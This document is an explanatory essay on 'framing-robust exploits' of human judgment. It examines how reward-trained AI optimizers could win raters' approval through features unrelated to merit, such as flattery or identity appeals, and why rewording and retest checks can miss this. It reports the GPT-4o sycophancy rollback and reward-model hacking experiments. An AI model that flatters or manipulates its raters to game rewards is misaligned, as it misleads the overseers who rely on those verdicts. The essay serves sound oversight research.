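# Framing-robust exploits of human judgment, and why invariance checks are necessary but not sufficient

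## Human verdicts as a target, and how an invariance check works

A framing-robust exploit of human judgment is an input that wins people over for reasons unrelated to its merit, and still does so when it is reworded, reordered or shown to them on another day. The idea comes from AI safety. Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge whether a piece of advice is sound or a reply is harmful, because no answer key exists for such outputs. One way to test these verdicts is an invariance check, which means changing something that should make no difference and seeing whether the verdict changes. A framing-robust exploit would pass this check because it would still win people over after the change.

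### Training on approval

People can often recognize a good answer even though they find it very hard to write down what makes it good. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) gives this as the reason human feedback is central to AI development. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater (a person whose verdict helps to train, select or approve AI outputs) reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Comparisons work well because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes, raters don't have to keep their scores consistent from one answer to the next. A second program, the reward model, learns from many of these picks to predict which answer a rater would prefer.

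Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes the usual assumption behind this step, the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each pick as a noisy reading of a hidden difference in quality. If R₁ and R₂ are the scores of two answers, then

P(the rater picks answer 1) = σ(R₁ − R₂),

where σ, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of two points wins about 88 percent of the time. Then comes the language model itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

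The scores are useful even without further training. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. A language model can also replace the human rater, as a model judge, at much lower cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes both practices and says that many systems keep some human supervision to anchor quality. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model mentions preference data used during reinforcement learning.

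Reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling are both optimizers, meaning they search for outputs that score well, and they use only the score to do it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the premise that increasing a learned reward should also increase what people value, if the reward is a good proxy for it. This can fail without any visible sign. Wu randomly swapped the "better" and "worse" labels in half of a set of preference data, which removed the raters' preferences from the data, and trained a reward model on it. Wu then used this model to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The winning answers' scores kept rising as the pool grew, which was bound to happen because the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of 8 whatever the scores measure. But a reward model trained on the intact labels rated the winners no better than answers picked at random. Scores from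 the model trained on swapped labels tended to track answer length.

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts how an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the user tests and began rolling it back three days after the release was complete. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

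Flattery of this kind is an exploit, meaning an input that changes a verdict through a feature irrelevant to whether the verdict is right. This exploit was clumsy, and people caught it over a weekend. The worry is that a stronger optimizer could find exploits that are harder to catch.

### Adversarial examples, in machines and in people

Machine learning has a well-studied precedent in adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. In image recognition, they are usually photographs with a small, carefully computed change. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, by Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, mentions a school bus that a vision model labels an ostrich, and a panda that it labels a gibbon after a change too faint for a standard image file to store. The attacker repeatedly computes and applies the small pixel change that most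 raises the probability of the wrong label. The resulting images often fool other models the attacker never had access to, and do so more reliably if the attacker optimized against several models at once. Some still work after the picture is geometrically transformed, or under the changing light of a real camera, so a machine's error can persist through changes that should have corrected it.

Elsayed and colleagues then tested such images on people. They designed the images to fool ten vision models at once, flashed them at 38 volunteers for about a fifteenth of a second, and asked which of two things each picture showed. In one condition, neither option was correct. For example, a volunteer might see an airplane and have to choose between cat and dog. Volunteers were more likely to choose the animal that the added pattern was designed to suggest. With unlimited time, people generally identified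 the pictures correctly. This is a narrow result about hurried perception. However, Sohl-Dickstein, one of the co-authors, later wrote in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023) that the targeted manipulation of people was one of his biggest worries about AI.

In a 2018 forum post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, extended the concern about adversarial examples from vision to considered judgment. Dai wrote that machine-learning systems tend to go wrong on adversarial inputs and in conditions unlike their training, and that there seems to be no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. Even an AI that sincerely tries to find out what people most want or like could in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values, and one that supplies moral arguments on request could supply wrong ones that convince people. Dai also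 argued that training an AI to manipulate people is easier than training one to protect them, because it is easy to measure whether someone came to accept a belief, but nobody has a clear way to tell manipulation apart from useful information.

The best early objection came from a researcher in the comment thread, who thought the analogy weaker than it looks because people have slow, explicit reasoning that ought to notice when something is off. Dai replied that explicit reasoning probably has adversarial examples too, namely "arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong". The researcher agreed on balance, but added that human reasoning has worked well in settings far from the ones it evolved in, whereas image models fail on inputs very close to their training data. That seems a fair point, and it suggests that exploits of careful reasoning may be much harder to find than adversarial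 images.

Dai granted that people have a kind of safety mechanism, in which quick intuition and slow reasoning check each other and a person feels confused when they disagree. But both can err in the same direction, and Dai doubted that the mechanism would withstand stronger optimization than other humans can apply. This was an argument by analogy, and nobody in the thread offered an experiment. It did identify the weak point of any test that looks for disagreement, which is that the test misses errors that agree with each other.

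### Consistency in place of an answer key

Another commenter asked Dai what it could mean for a person's values to be mistaken when those values are supposed to be the standard. The question also arises in practice. Elsayed and colleagues knew what the original photograph showed, so they could say that their volunteers were wrong. But they warned that anyone trying to fool people who have no time limit will first need a better source of truth than human labels.

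Such a source exists for some AI outputs. A program can compare the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code, and developers use both as rewards. However, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* points out that math rewards typically ignore the intermediate steps and that code tests have limited coverage. Many other verdicts have no correct answer on record to compare with, such as whether a reply about grief was kind enough or whether a policy memo weighed its evidence fairly.

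Psychologists faced this difficulty long before AI developers did. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) compared inconsistent judgments to a hiker's changing impressions of mountain peaks. If one peak looks taller from one spot and the other looks taller from another, you can tell that at least one impression is mistaken "even when you have no access to the correct answer".

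In their best-known demonstration, they asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A, the sure thing. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under Program C, while under Program D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose C, the sure thing.

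A and C describe the same outcome, since saving 200 out of 600 leaves 400 dead, and B and D are the same gamble. The only difference is whether the text counts lives saved or lives lost. This is a framing effect, a change in description that shifts people's choices without changing the facts. If the two groups were alike, at least half of these people (72 minus 22 percent) would have answered differently had they read the other version. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal in several groups, including university faculty and physicians.

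The experiment doesn't show which answer is right. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged this, remarking that the modern theory of rational choice adopted coherence as its only standard to avoid the difficult problem of justifying values. People who test raters for consistency likewise check for coherence without having to settle which verdicts are right.

### One check, step by step

Suppose a town asks an AI system whether to replace its old water mains now or in ten years. The system writes a memo in favor of replacing them now, and a rater gives the memo 80 out of 100 for soundness. It may take a decade to find out whether the memo deserved that score. An invariance check on the score could go like this.

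1. Record the score and decide in advance how large a shift will count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, treated a gap of up to 15 points between equivalent items as consistent, 16 to 30 as marginal and anything above 30 as strongly inconsistent. Fifteen points is roughly the ordinary spread in one rater's own scores.
2. Reword the memo. Someone rewrites it so that every fact, reason and recommendation stays and the sentences change. "Four mains in a hundred burst each year" becomes "ninety-six in a hundred get through the year".
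3. Reorder it. The argument about cost now comes before the argument about safety. If the rater is comparing two memos, the one that came first goes second.
4. Ask again on another day, when the rater is more rested or more tired, and keep the earlier score out of sight.
5. Compare the scores. If they stay within the limit from the first step, the verdict passes.

Hiding the earlier score matters because a rater who sees it may well defend it instead of judging afresh. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 raters picked the better of two AI responses and then had to justify their choice. On some trials, the page showed them the response they had rejected, labeled as their selection. They caught only 9 percent of 200 such swaps, and some of them praised the text they had just turned down. It also helps to change one thing at a time, because if the wording and the day both change, there is no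 way to tell which one moved the score. Combining three wordings, two orders and two days already requires twelve readings of one memo.

In symbols, let J(x, s) be the score that a rater in state s gives to input x, and let T be the transformation set, the particular list of changes that the check applies. The verdict passes if

|J(t(x), s′) − J(x, s)| ≤ ε

for every change t in T and every state s′ in which someone asks the rater again, where ε is the limit from the first step. Everything depends on the list, and a person has to write it.

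Human ratings fail invariance checks often enough to make the checks worth running. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for natural repeats in two existing collections of ratings. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and gave one 100 and the other 0. Across the pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 70.8 percent of ratings were consistent and 16.7 percent differed by more than 30 points. These percentages come from only three pairs, which were close in meaning but not exact paraphrases, so they only roughly indicate how common the problem is.

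Developers seldom run this kind of check. Ghafouri and colleagues found that most RLHF datasets cannot support one, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review that found most major RLHF papers did not report how much their raters agreed.

Now suppose the memo about the water mains scores 80, 78, 83 and 81. It passes the invariance check, but the town still does not know whether the memo is sound. The claim under examination is that a verdict must pass such a check to deserve trust, but that passing is not enough. A capable optimizer could find inputs that persuade a rater in every wording, in every order and on every day, through something unrelated to whether the rater is right.

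## What makes an input a framing-robust exploit

The memo about the water mains scored between 78 and 83 in every version. Suppose it contained the sentence "Anyone who has really lived in this town knows those pipes are finished", and that this sentence accounted for much of the memo's persuasive effect. Nobody could tell this from the four scores. Finding out would require a score from another reader who saw the same memo without the sentence.

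### The force of a feature

Let J(x, s) now stand for the chance that a rater in state s approves input x, which is easier to work with than a score out of 100. Let x⁺ be an input with some feature and x⁻ the same input without it. The force of the feature is the difference it makes to the chance of approval:

force = J(x⁺, s) − J(x⁻, s)

If the rater would approve the memo 80 percent of the time with the sentence and 50 percent of the time without it, the sentence has a force of 0.3. The force is robust over a transformation set T and a set of rater states S if it never drops below some threshold γ:

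J(t(x⁺), s) − J(t(x⁻), s) ≥ γ for every t in T and every s in S.

Under the formula, the version of the memo with the feature must come out ahead by at least γ each time both versions are reworded, reordered, or given to tired raters. The feature here is the appeal to belonging, however it is worded. An input is a framing-robust exploit if it has a feature whose effect is robust in this sense and which has no bearing on whether the approval is right. The formula covers only the first condition.

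The formula has a precedent in image recognition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if the correlation stays above a threshold even after an adversary picks the most damaging change from a permitted set. They also showed that a fragile feature can be relevant. They added a tiny perturbation to each training image so that a standard model assigned it to another class, then relabeled the image as that class. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a new model trained on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labeled ones, so the faint patterns must have carried real information about the classes. A framing-robust exploit is the reverse, a feature that survives changes of framing but carries no information about merit.

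Requiring an input to meet the threshold for every member of T is strict. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used an average instead. The researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to make an image classifier label it a rifle from any angle, then photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photos, gave another wrong answer in 16 and correctly labeled it a turtle in 2. Those two correct answers don't make the pattern harmless, so it seems sensible to read "every" as "nearly every" for human raters too.

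### Variation and level

An invariance check measures how much J varies, but the exploit lies in its level. Here are some invented numbers for the memo.

| | Original | Reworded | Reordered | Another day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval with the sentence | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Chance of approval without it | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Force | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The check compares the numbers in the top row with each other, and the memo passes because they lie within 0.05 of one another. It would also pass if the sentence added 0.1 to every reading, or nothing, because adding the same amount to every reading doesn't change the differences between them.

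An exploit with a robust force can still fail the check. A tired rater might approve far fewer memos of any kind, so the verdict would change even though the exploit still worked. The definition limits how large that change can be. Since J(x⁻, s) cannot be below 0, a force of at least γ means that J(x⁺, s) lies between γ and 1, so its values for any two choices of s differ by at most 1 − γ. That permits a swing of 0.7 when γ is 0.3, which any reasonable check would catch, but only 0.05 when γ is 0.95. An exploit is therefore sure to pass only if its force is close to 1, and a weaker one passes only if the rest of the rater's judgment also stays stable.

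### Taking a feature out

Measuring a feature's force requires a version of the text without it, but it is hard to remove one feature without changing others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem with reward models in *RATE*. They had a language model rewrite responses to flip one attribute, such as positive or negative sentiment, and told it to change nothing else. It nearly always fixed typos as well, so comparing the original with the rewrite would mix the effect of sentiment with that of better spelling. They therefore had the model flip the attribute back in a second rewrite and compared the two rewrites, since both had lost their typos. The accidental changes cancel out on average if the rewriter makes the same kinds of changes in both directions and if their effect on the score simply adds to that of the attribute.

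Reber and colleagues distinguish between the effect of removing an attribute from responses that have it and the effect of adding it to responses that lack it. The two can differ a lot. For a suspected exploit, removal is the effect to measure, because the response already has the attribute.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) applies a similar design to model judges. In one condition, a language model edits pairs of answers so that the worse answer gains a superficial feature and the better one loses it. In another, the judge reads that a majority preferred the worse answer. If either manipulation makes the judge switch from the better answer to the worse one, something other than quality influenced its choice.

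Human raters are harder to test because a person who has read the sentence about real townspeople can't be made to forget it. Different people therefore have to read the two versions, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. The measured force is then an average over a group, and the force may be large for some raters and zero for others.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a good model of an exploit that survives repeated checking. Two lines of equal length end in fins, and the line whose fins splay outward looks longer than the line whose fins fold back like arrowheads. Supposedly, the illusion persists when you turn the figure, look again or know the trick, and only a ruler exposes it. Some of these claims hold up better than others.

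The best-supported feature of such an input is that it still works on people who know the trick. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, people who have seen someone measure the two lines, and can tell you that they are equal, still see one as longer. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, recount how the philosopher Jerry Fodor built a theory of the mind partly on this fact.

The illusion also persists with repetition, at least for a while. Amir and Firestone describe a study, published in 1901, in which the anthropologist W.H.R. Rivers had Murray Islanders adjust a sliding version of the figure until the lines looked equal, over ten trials. All of them set the lines to clearly different lengths. Longer practice might still weaken the illusion, and visual expertise may help a little. In *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, people with visual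 expertise compared the lines correctly 96 percent of the time when the real difference in length was large, against 87 percent for other people. They did no better than others when the difference was small.

The usual account is weakest when the figure is rotated. *Geometrical illusions are not always where you think they are* reports erratic results for Müller-Lyer patterns at different orientations, which varied strongly from person to person and showed no simple symmetry when the patterns were upside down. The review also suggests that placing the two patterns one above the other may have been a mistake, so it is hard to say how much of the inconsistency comes from the illusion itself.

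The viewer's state matters too. In *Testing day*, Mundy (2014) randomly assigned 306 people to three groups. One group spent five minutes attending to the overall shape of some figures, another spent five minutes attending to their small parts, and the third was a control group. Afterwards, the illusion was stronger in people who had attended to the overall shape and weaker in those who had attended to the parts.

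Researchers have long disagreed about whether everyone sees the illusion. Studies from the 1960s reported that American students saw it strongly, while members of some other societies, such as the San of southern Africa, saw almost none. Amir and Firestone think the cultural explanation is almost certainly false. They point out that the illusion appears in other animals and in people born blind who later gain sight, and that the old data conflict. In Rivers's follow-up work, two groups in the forests of southern India saw the illusion more strongly than the English did.

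The direction of the illusion is much more stable than its size. An invariance check with a tight limit might well flag the illusion, while a check that only recorded which line looks longer would usually pass it.

The claim about the ruler is also slightly too strong, because you can expose the Müller-Lyer illusion by covering the fins. The lines then look about equal, which shows that the fins caused the apparent difference. This is the with-and-without comparison that defines force. But it counts against the first impression only because everybody already knows that fins have nothing to do with length. With a memo, people may disagree about which parts are irrelevant to the judgment.

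The analogy to the Müller-Lyer illusion also breaks down because people who know about the illusion still see unequal lines but will say that they are equal. An exploit of human judgment has to change the judgment itself, so one that works only on raters who haven't heard of it is weaker than the analogy suggests.

### Things that look like exploits

The extra appeal of the sure option in the disease problem depended on one wording, so it was not robust. A good mood can raise approval for an afternoon, but a second reading on a worse day will show the difference. Invariance checks are suited to catching both effects.

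Invariance checks don't catch honest mistakes, which can be as stable as any exploit. Suppose a memo recommends replacing a town's water mains early and says that four in a hundred burst each year, when the true figure is one. A rater may approve the memo in every wording and on every day. This is a mistake rather than an exploit because the burst rate ought to affect the verdict, and looking up the true rate would correct the error. A rater's values can also be stable. Someone who would always rather pay early than risk a flood will keep favoring the memo, and if the town wants to know what its residents prefer, that preference is part of the right answer.

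Sound arguments are the hardest inputs to distinguish from exploits. If we delete the paragraph showing that repairs will soon cost more than new pipes, approval drops in every wording, in every order and on every day, because the reasoning is good. The numbers could be identical to those in the table above, so we can't distinguish a strong argument from a strong exploit by measuring force, however carefully. To distinguish them, we have to define what it means for a feature to have no bearing on whether a verdict is right.

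### Two tests that need no answer key

Philosophers who study manipulation have worked on a closely related problem and haven't settled it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes one family of views on which manipulation bypasses reason. If that means bypassing reason completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then charm and guilt trips don't count as manipulation, though most people would call them manipulative.

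Intent doesn't help much either, because an optimizer may not have any. *Rethinking Manipulation* offers an account that fits optimizers better, using YouTube's "watch next" system as its example. The system optimizes for influence, and nothing in the process favors videos that give the viewer reasons. This also describes a search for approval well. But the account classifies the process rather than the inputs it finds, and a search that doesn't favor reasons could still turn up a sound argument.

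Another possible test for an exploit is to tell the rater what produced the verdict and see whether they withdraw it. This draws on Alan Strudler's claim, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that someone is manipulated if a chain of events changes their behavior "only because the person is unaware of that chain". The encyclopedia also mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". A patient who learns that the phrasing tipped their decision has a reason to reconsider it, unlike a rater who learns that a correct calculation tipped their verdict.

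The withdrawal test has trouble with overt influences. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is sometimes overt, as in nagging and peer pressure. A rater can notice that a reply is flattering, enjoy it and approve it anyway. People also defend their verdicts, as Wu's raters did when they praised text they had just rejected. The explanation given to the rater can also mislead, since a skillful one could make someone ashamed of having accepted a good argument.

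The second test is whether the input would work as well for the opposite conclusion. It comes from *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. A health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker who got lung cancer. A tobacco company can make one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and survived thanks to research the company funded. The essay assumes that, with good filmmakers, both will convince people equally well whatever the facts are. In ideal conditions, logical debate favors whoever is right. A follow-up post, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, calls tools that serve either side equally "symmetric".

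The sentence about real townspeople looks symmetric, because "Anyone who has really lived in this town knows those pipes have years left in them" would work equally well in a memo for waiting. The repair costs can't be reversed to support waiting unless someone falsifies them. This test has the advantage of not relying on the rater's self-knowledge, and experiments in which an AI argues both sides of a question can measure how symmetric an input is.

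However, clear writing also helps both sides, and nobody should want to remove it. Clear writing seems to make it easier to compare the two memos on their merits, whereas the townspeople sentence doesn't, but this distinction depends on the idea of merit, which the test was supposed to avoid. The test also misses exploits that help only one side. In a town that prides itself on thrift, an appeal to thrifty people may work well for delay and badly for spending, even in a year when delay would be ruinous.

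Neither test defines an exploit on its own, but they fail in different cases. A feature is a strong candidate if it works for either conclusion and raters disown it once they know about it. Flattery often meets only the first condition, and a one-sided appeal to thrift may meet only the second.

### Hard cases

Some identity appeals carry real information. A writer who mentions the smell in the east-side basements every March has probably lived there, and a resident may know things about the pipes that a consultant doesn't. This evidence is lost when the appeal is removed, so some of the appeal's effect on readers is legitimate.

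Survey experiments in political science have the same problem. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that calling an imaginary country "a democracy" also changes what people believe about where it is, so any difference in people's answers might come from those other beliefs. Only 14 percent of the scenario-based experiments they reviewed showed any sign that the researchers were aware of this. They found that asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. Spelling out background details helped, but only for those details and closely related ones. Telling a story in which the attribute came about by chance tended to reduce the problem for background details in general, though it raised other issues.

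The last two remedies could be adapted for raters. Both versions of the memo could state that the author has lived in town for thirty years, so that the appeal no longer adds this fact. Or raters could be told that a coin toss decided whether the sentence was included. If the appeal still swayed them, the effect would be hard to explain by what the sentence reveals about the author. If it no longer did, the result would be less clear, because telling raters about the coin toss also draws their attention to the sentence and may put them on guard.

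Suppose the town should replace its mains, and the rater approves the memo because of the sentence about townspeople. The verdict is correct, but the sentence is still an exploit, since it would have won approval just as well in a memo that recommended waiting. This matters more when the approval is used in training than when only one memo is at stake, because the reward strengthens the habit of writing such sentences, including in memos that are wrong.

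The third case is a rater who endorses the bias. When told that the appeal to local people made the difference, this rater answers, "Good, I trust people like me." Under the withdrawal test, this is not an exploit. That result is right if the rater was asked which memo they would rather read, since that is a matter of taste. But if they were asked whether the pipes will last ten years, endorsing the bias doesn't make it relevant to the answer.

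### The argument in numbered form

With these definitions, the case against relying on invariance checks alone goes as follows.

1. Raters have stable dispositions to approve inputs with certain features, whatever the merit of the input.
2. An optimizer that searches for approval can find inputs that trigger these dispositions.
3. The force of those inputs survives every change in T and every rater state in S.
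4. So the verdict passes the invariance check, even though an exploit produced it.

The step from 3 to 4 also requires assuming that nothing else makes the chance of approval vary by more than the check allows. This is often plausible, and a memo that fails for some other reason will be caught only by luck.

The first premise requires that people respond to things besides merit, and that these responses stay stable across framings. Hardly anyone would deny that people respond to such things, but stability is a more demanding requirement. Many known biases depend on a particular phrasing or mood, which is why invariance checks catch them. Appeals to identity are an obvious candidate for an influence that persists across framings. GPT-4o's flattery gives the second premise some support, although people soon noticed it.

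The third premise is the most open to doubt. Athalye and colleagues, who made the turtle, found that a larger range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. For example, fooling a classifier takes a smaller change when the image is only rotated by up to 30 degrees than when it is rotated, shifted and rescaled. If persuasion works similarly, each change that a tester adds to T would force the optimizer to use cruder exploits, which would be easier to spot. But this comparison may make the tester's job look easier than it is. An attacker who alters an image usually has to keep the pattern faint so that people don't notice it, while a persuasive sentence can be fully visible, as the one about the townspeople was in every version of the memo.

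## Why failing an invariance check counts against a verdict, and when it does not

Suppose the original memo about the water mains scored 80 but the reworded version scored 45. Most people would then trust the 80 less.

1. Both versions carry the same information about whether the memo is sound.
2. A verdict that tracks soundness depends only on that information.
3. So a verdict that tracks soundness would be the same for both versions.
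4. The verdicts differ, so at least one of them depends on something else.

The argument is valid, so anyone defending the rater has to reject a premise. Some psychologists deny that ordinary rewordings carry the same information, and the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez denies that a rational judgment must ignore how something is described.

### What a choice of words gives away

People rate ground beef more favorably when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". The usual explanation is that "lean" has nicer associations. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) propose instead that a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions can itself tell the listener something. For example, "75% lean" may suggest that beef is usually less lean (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Sher and McKenzie call two descriptions information-equivalent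 only if the speaker's choice between them tells listeners nothing relevant to their own decision. They argue that a framing effect is not evidence of irrationality unless the descriptions are equivalent in this stricter sense.

In *Description invariance*, Fisher (2023) discusses a basketball player who made 40 percent of his shots and missed 60 percent. People rate him higher when they read about the shots he made. But speakers tend to mention the shots a player made when that number is relatively high, and listeners notice this. The speaker's choice of wording is therefore useful evidence for someone who doesn't know what a good shooting rate is. Some people may also take "made 40 percent" to mean at least 40 percent and "missed 60 percent" to mean at least 60 percent, in which case the two sentences describe different performances.

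The rewording suggested earlier for the memo has the same problem. An engineer who writes that four mains in a hundred burst each year probably thinks four is a lot, while one who writes that ninety-six stay intact probably doesn't. A rater who doesn't know the normal burst rate could therefore reasonably find the case for early replacement weaker in the second version.

This defense works only if the leaked information is relevant to the question. In another of Fisher's examples, a customer rates the fit of a dress higher when the shop assistant calls it "the Givenchy one" instead of "the yellow one". The customer has learned something about the dress that is irrelevant to how well it fits.

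The defense also assumes that the speaker chose the words to inform. Leong and Lim (2018) describe leakage as typical of cooperative settings and ask whether listeners adapt when their interests diverge from the speaker's. An optimizer that searches for approval will settle on "burst" if that word scores well, whatever the normal burst rate is. A rater who concludes from the word that four in a hundred is high has made a reasonable inference, but the word is no evidence of the normal rate, so the failed check still counts against the verdict.

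Testers can reduce leakage by stating the normal burst rate in both versions, or by making changes that reveal almost nothing. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, gave model judges texts that differed only in blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. Such differences seem to give a judge no good reason to change its verdict. Yet on student essays and on replies to harmful requests, the judges did worse on these layout tests than on any other kind. Each test used only about ten texts, so this result is rough.

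### Judging by the frame on purpose

Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, argues that a person can rationally value one outcome differently under two descriptions while knowing that it is the same outcome. The main example is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis or abandon his fleet. He would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, and he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. If o is that act, F₁ and F₂ are the two ways of framing it, and A is abandoning the fleet, his preferences are

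F₁(o) ≻ A ≻ F₂(o),

where ≻ means "is preferred to". Bermúdez's defense is that we always choose between outcomes under some description, and that a reason visible in one frame can be nearly invisible in another. Someone who looks at a complicated situation through several frames is taking more of the reasons into account, and ending up with conflicting preferences may be a sensible result.

Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, replies that the people in these examples know both frames describe the same outcome, which undermines the attempt to confine their preferences to framed outcomes. Zultan (2022) thinks Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. On this view, Agamemnon values obedience and hates killing his child, so he faces an ordinary, if horrible, trade-off. Sher and McKenzie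 (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, are more sympathetic to Bermúdez. They point out that the invariance principle presupposes complete preferences, meaning that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They doubt that rationality requires complete preferences, and if it doesn't, some framing effects may be rational.

Even if Bermúdez is right, the argument excuses few raters. Agamemnon is aware of both descriptions, whereas a rater who scores two versions of a memo weeks apart may not notice that they are equivalent. Bermúdez accepts that people in the classic framing experiments usually fail to notice this too, and that they typically retreat from their answers when someone points it out. The argument also applies only to decisions in which several values conflict. Judging whether pipes will last ten years involves no such conflict,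 but judging whether a reply to a grieving person was kind enough might, since the same reply can be both tactful and evasive. If a rater's score for that reply changes with the framing, the useful finding may be that the rater is torn between values.

### Two readings of "necessary"

The claim that passing an invariance check is necessary could mean that nobody should rely on a verdict unless it passes. It could also be read as the false claim that every verdict free of exploits will pass.

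An honest rater can fail an invariance check because of ordinary noise. Such a rater's scores for the same memo might scatter around 80 with a standard deviation of 10 points because of attention and mood. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 14 (10 times the square root of 2). If the scores follow a bell curve, a second reading will differ from the first by more than 15 points about 29 percent of the time. If the tester compares three further readings with the first, the chance that at least one exceeds that 15-point limit is about 58 percent. This rater would therefore usually fail a check with three changes, even if nothing had exploited them and the changes had no effect.

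A verdict can also fail the check because the case is close. If a rater approves a memo with probability p, two independent readings will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is about 10 percent when p is 0.95 and 50 percent when p is 0.5. A finely balanced memo can therefore fail half the time because the rater has no settled opinion about it. Incomplete preferences seem most plausible in such cases.

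The reading about reliance still holds in these examples. The town shouldn't spend millions based on one approval that could easily have gone the other way, however honest the rater was. It can average repeated scores instead. The mean of 16 independent scores from the noisy rater would have a standard deviation of only 2.5 points. But this reading applies only when the changes are equivalent for the question asked and the verdict moves by more than noise would explain.

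### How many moral judgments depend on the frame

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about moral intuitions, meaning moral beliefs not inferred from other beliefs. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People are more likely to approve of diverting it when the question mentions saving the five than when it mentions killing the one. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that moral intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where they are subject to framing effects, that such effects are common, and that we ought to know this. He concluded that our intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without independent support.

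Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, agrees that inconsistency reveals error even when nobody knows the moral truth. But a belief can be subject to framing effects and still be fairly reliable. How much framing undermines its reliability depends on how likely it is that the frame determined the belief, meaning that the person would have believed something incompatible if the frame alone had changed.

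Demaree-Cotton estimates this likelihood by subtracting one group's percentage from another's. In one experiment, Haidt and Baron had people read about a man who lies to sell a car he knows may be defective. The buyer was first a stranger, then an acquaintance, then a friend, or the order was reversed. Among those who read about the stranger first, 88 percent rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66 percent of those who read about the friend first. The difference is 22 points, so by this estimate a randomly chosen participant had a 22 percent chance of having a judgment determined by the order. That is well below the 45 percent that Sinnott-Armstrong had given as an example of a chance of error too high for justification.

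The average obscures large differences between answers, though. If the order pushed people in only one direction, it determined 22 of the 88 answers that lying to the friend was worse (25 percent) among people who read about the stranger first, and 22 of the 34 answers that it was no worse (about 65 percent) among people who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton uses the average because people outside a laboratory rarely know which frame they are in. Someone who runs an invariance check does know, and can treat answers in the direction the frame pushes as more doubtful.

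Subtraction can also underestimate how many people change their answers, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. With percentages of 88 and 66, anywhere from 22 to 46 percent of people could have changed their answers. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue that comparing separate groups cannot accurately measure how large these effects are. They tested the same people under different frames and conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

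*Reliable but not home free?* (2016) adds that framing can change how strongly people hold an intuition without changing the intuition itself. This matters when raters give scores. A rater might approve both versions of a memo but score them 85 and 55. The approval is consistent, but an optimizer trained on the scores would learn to favor the first wording.

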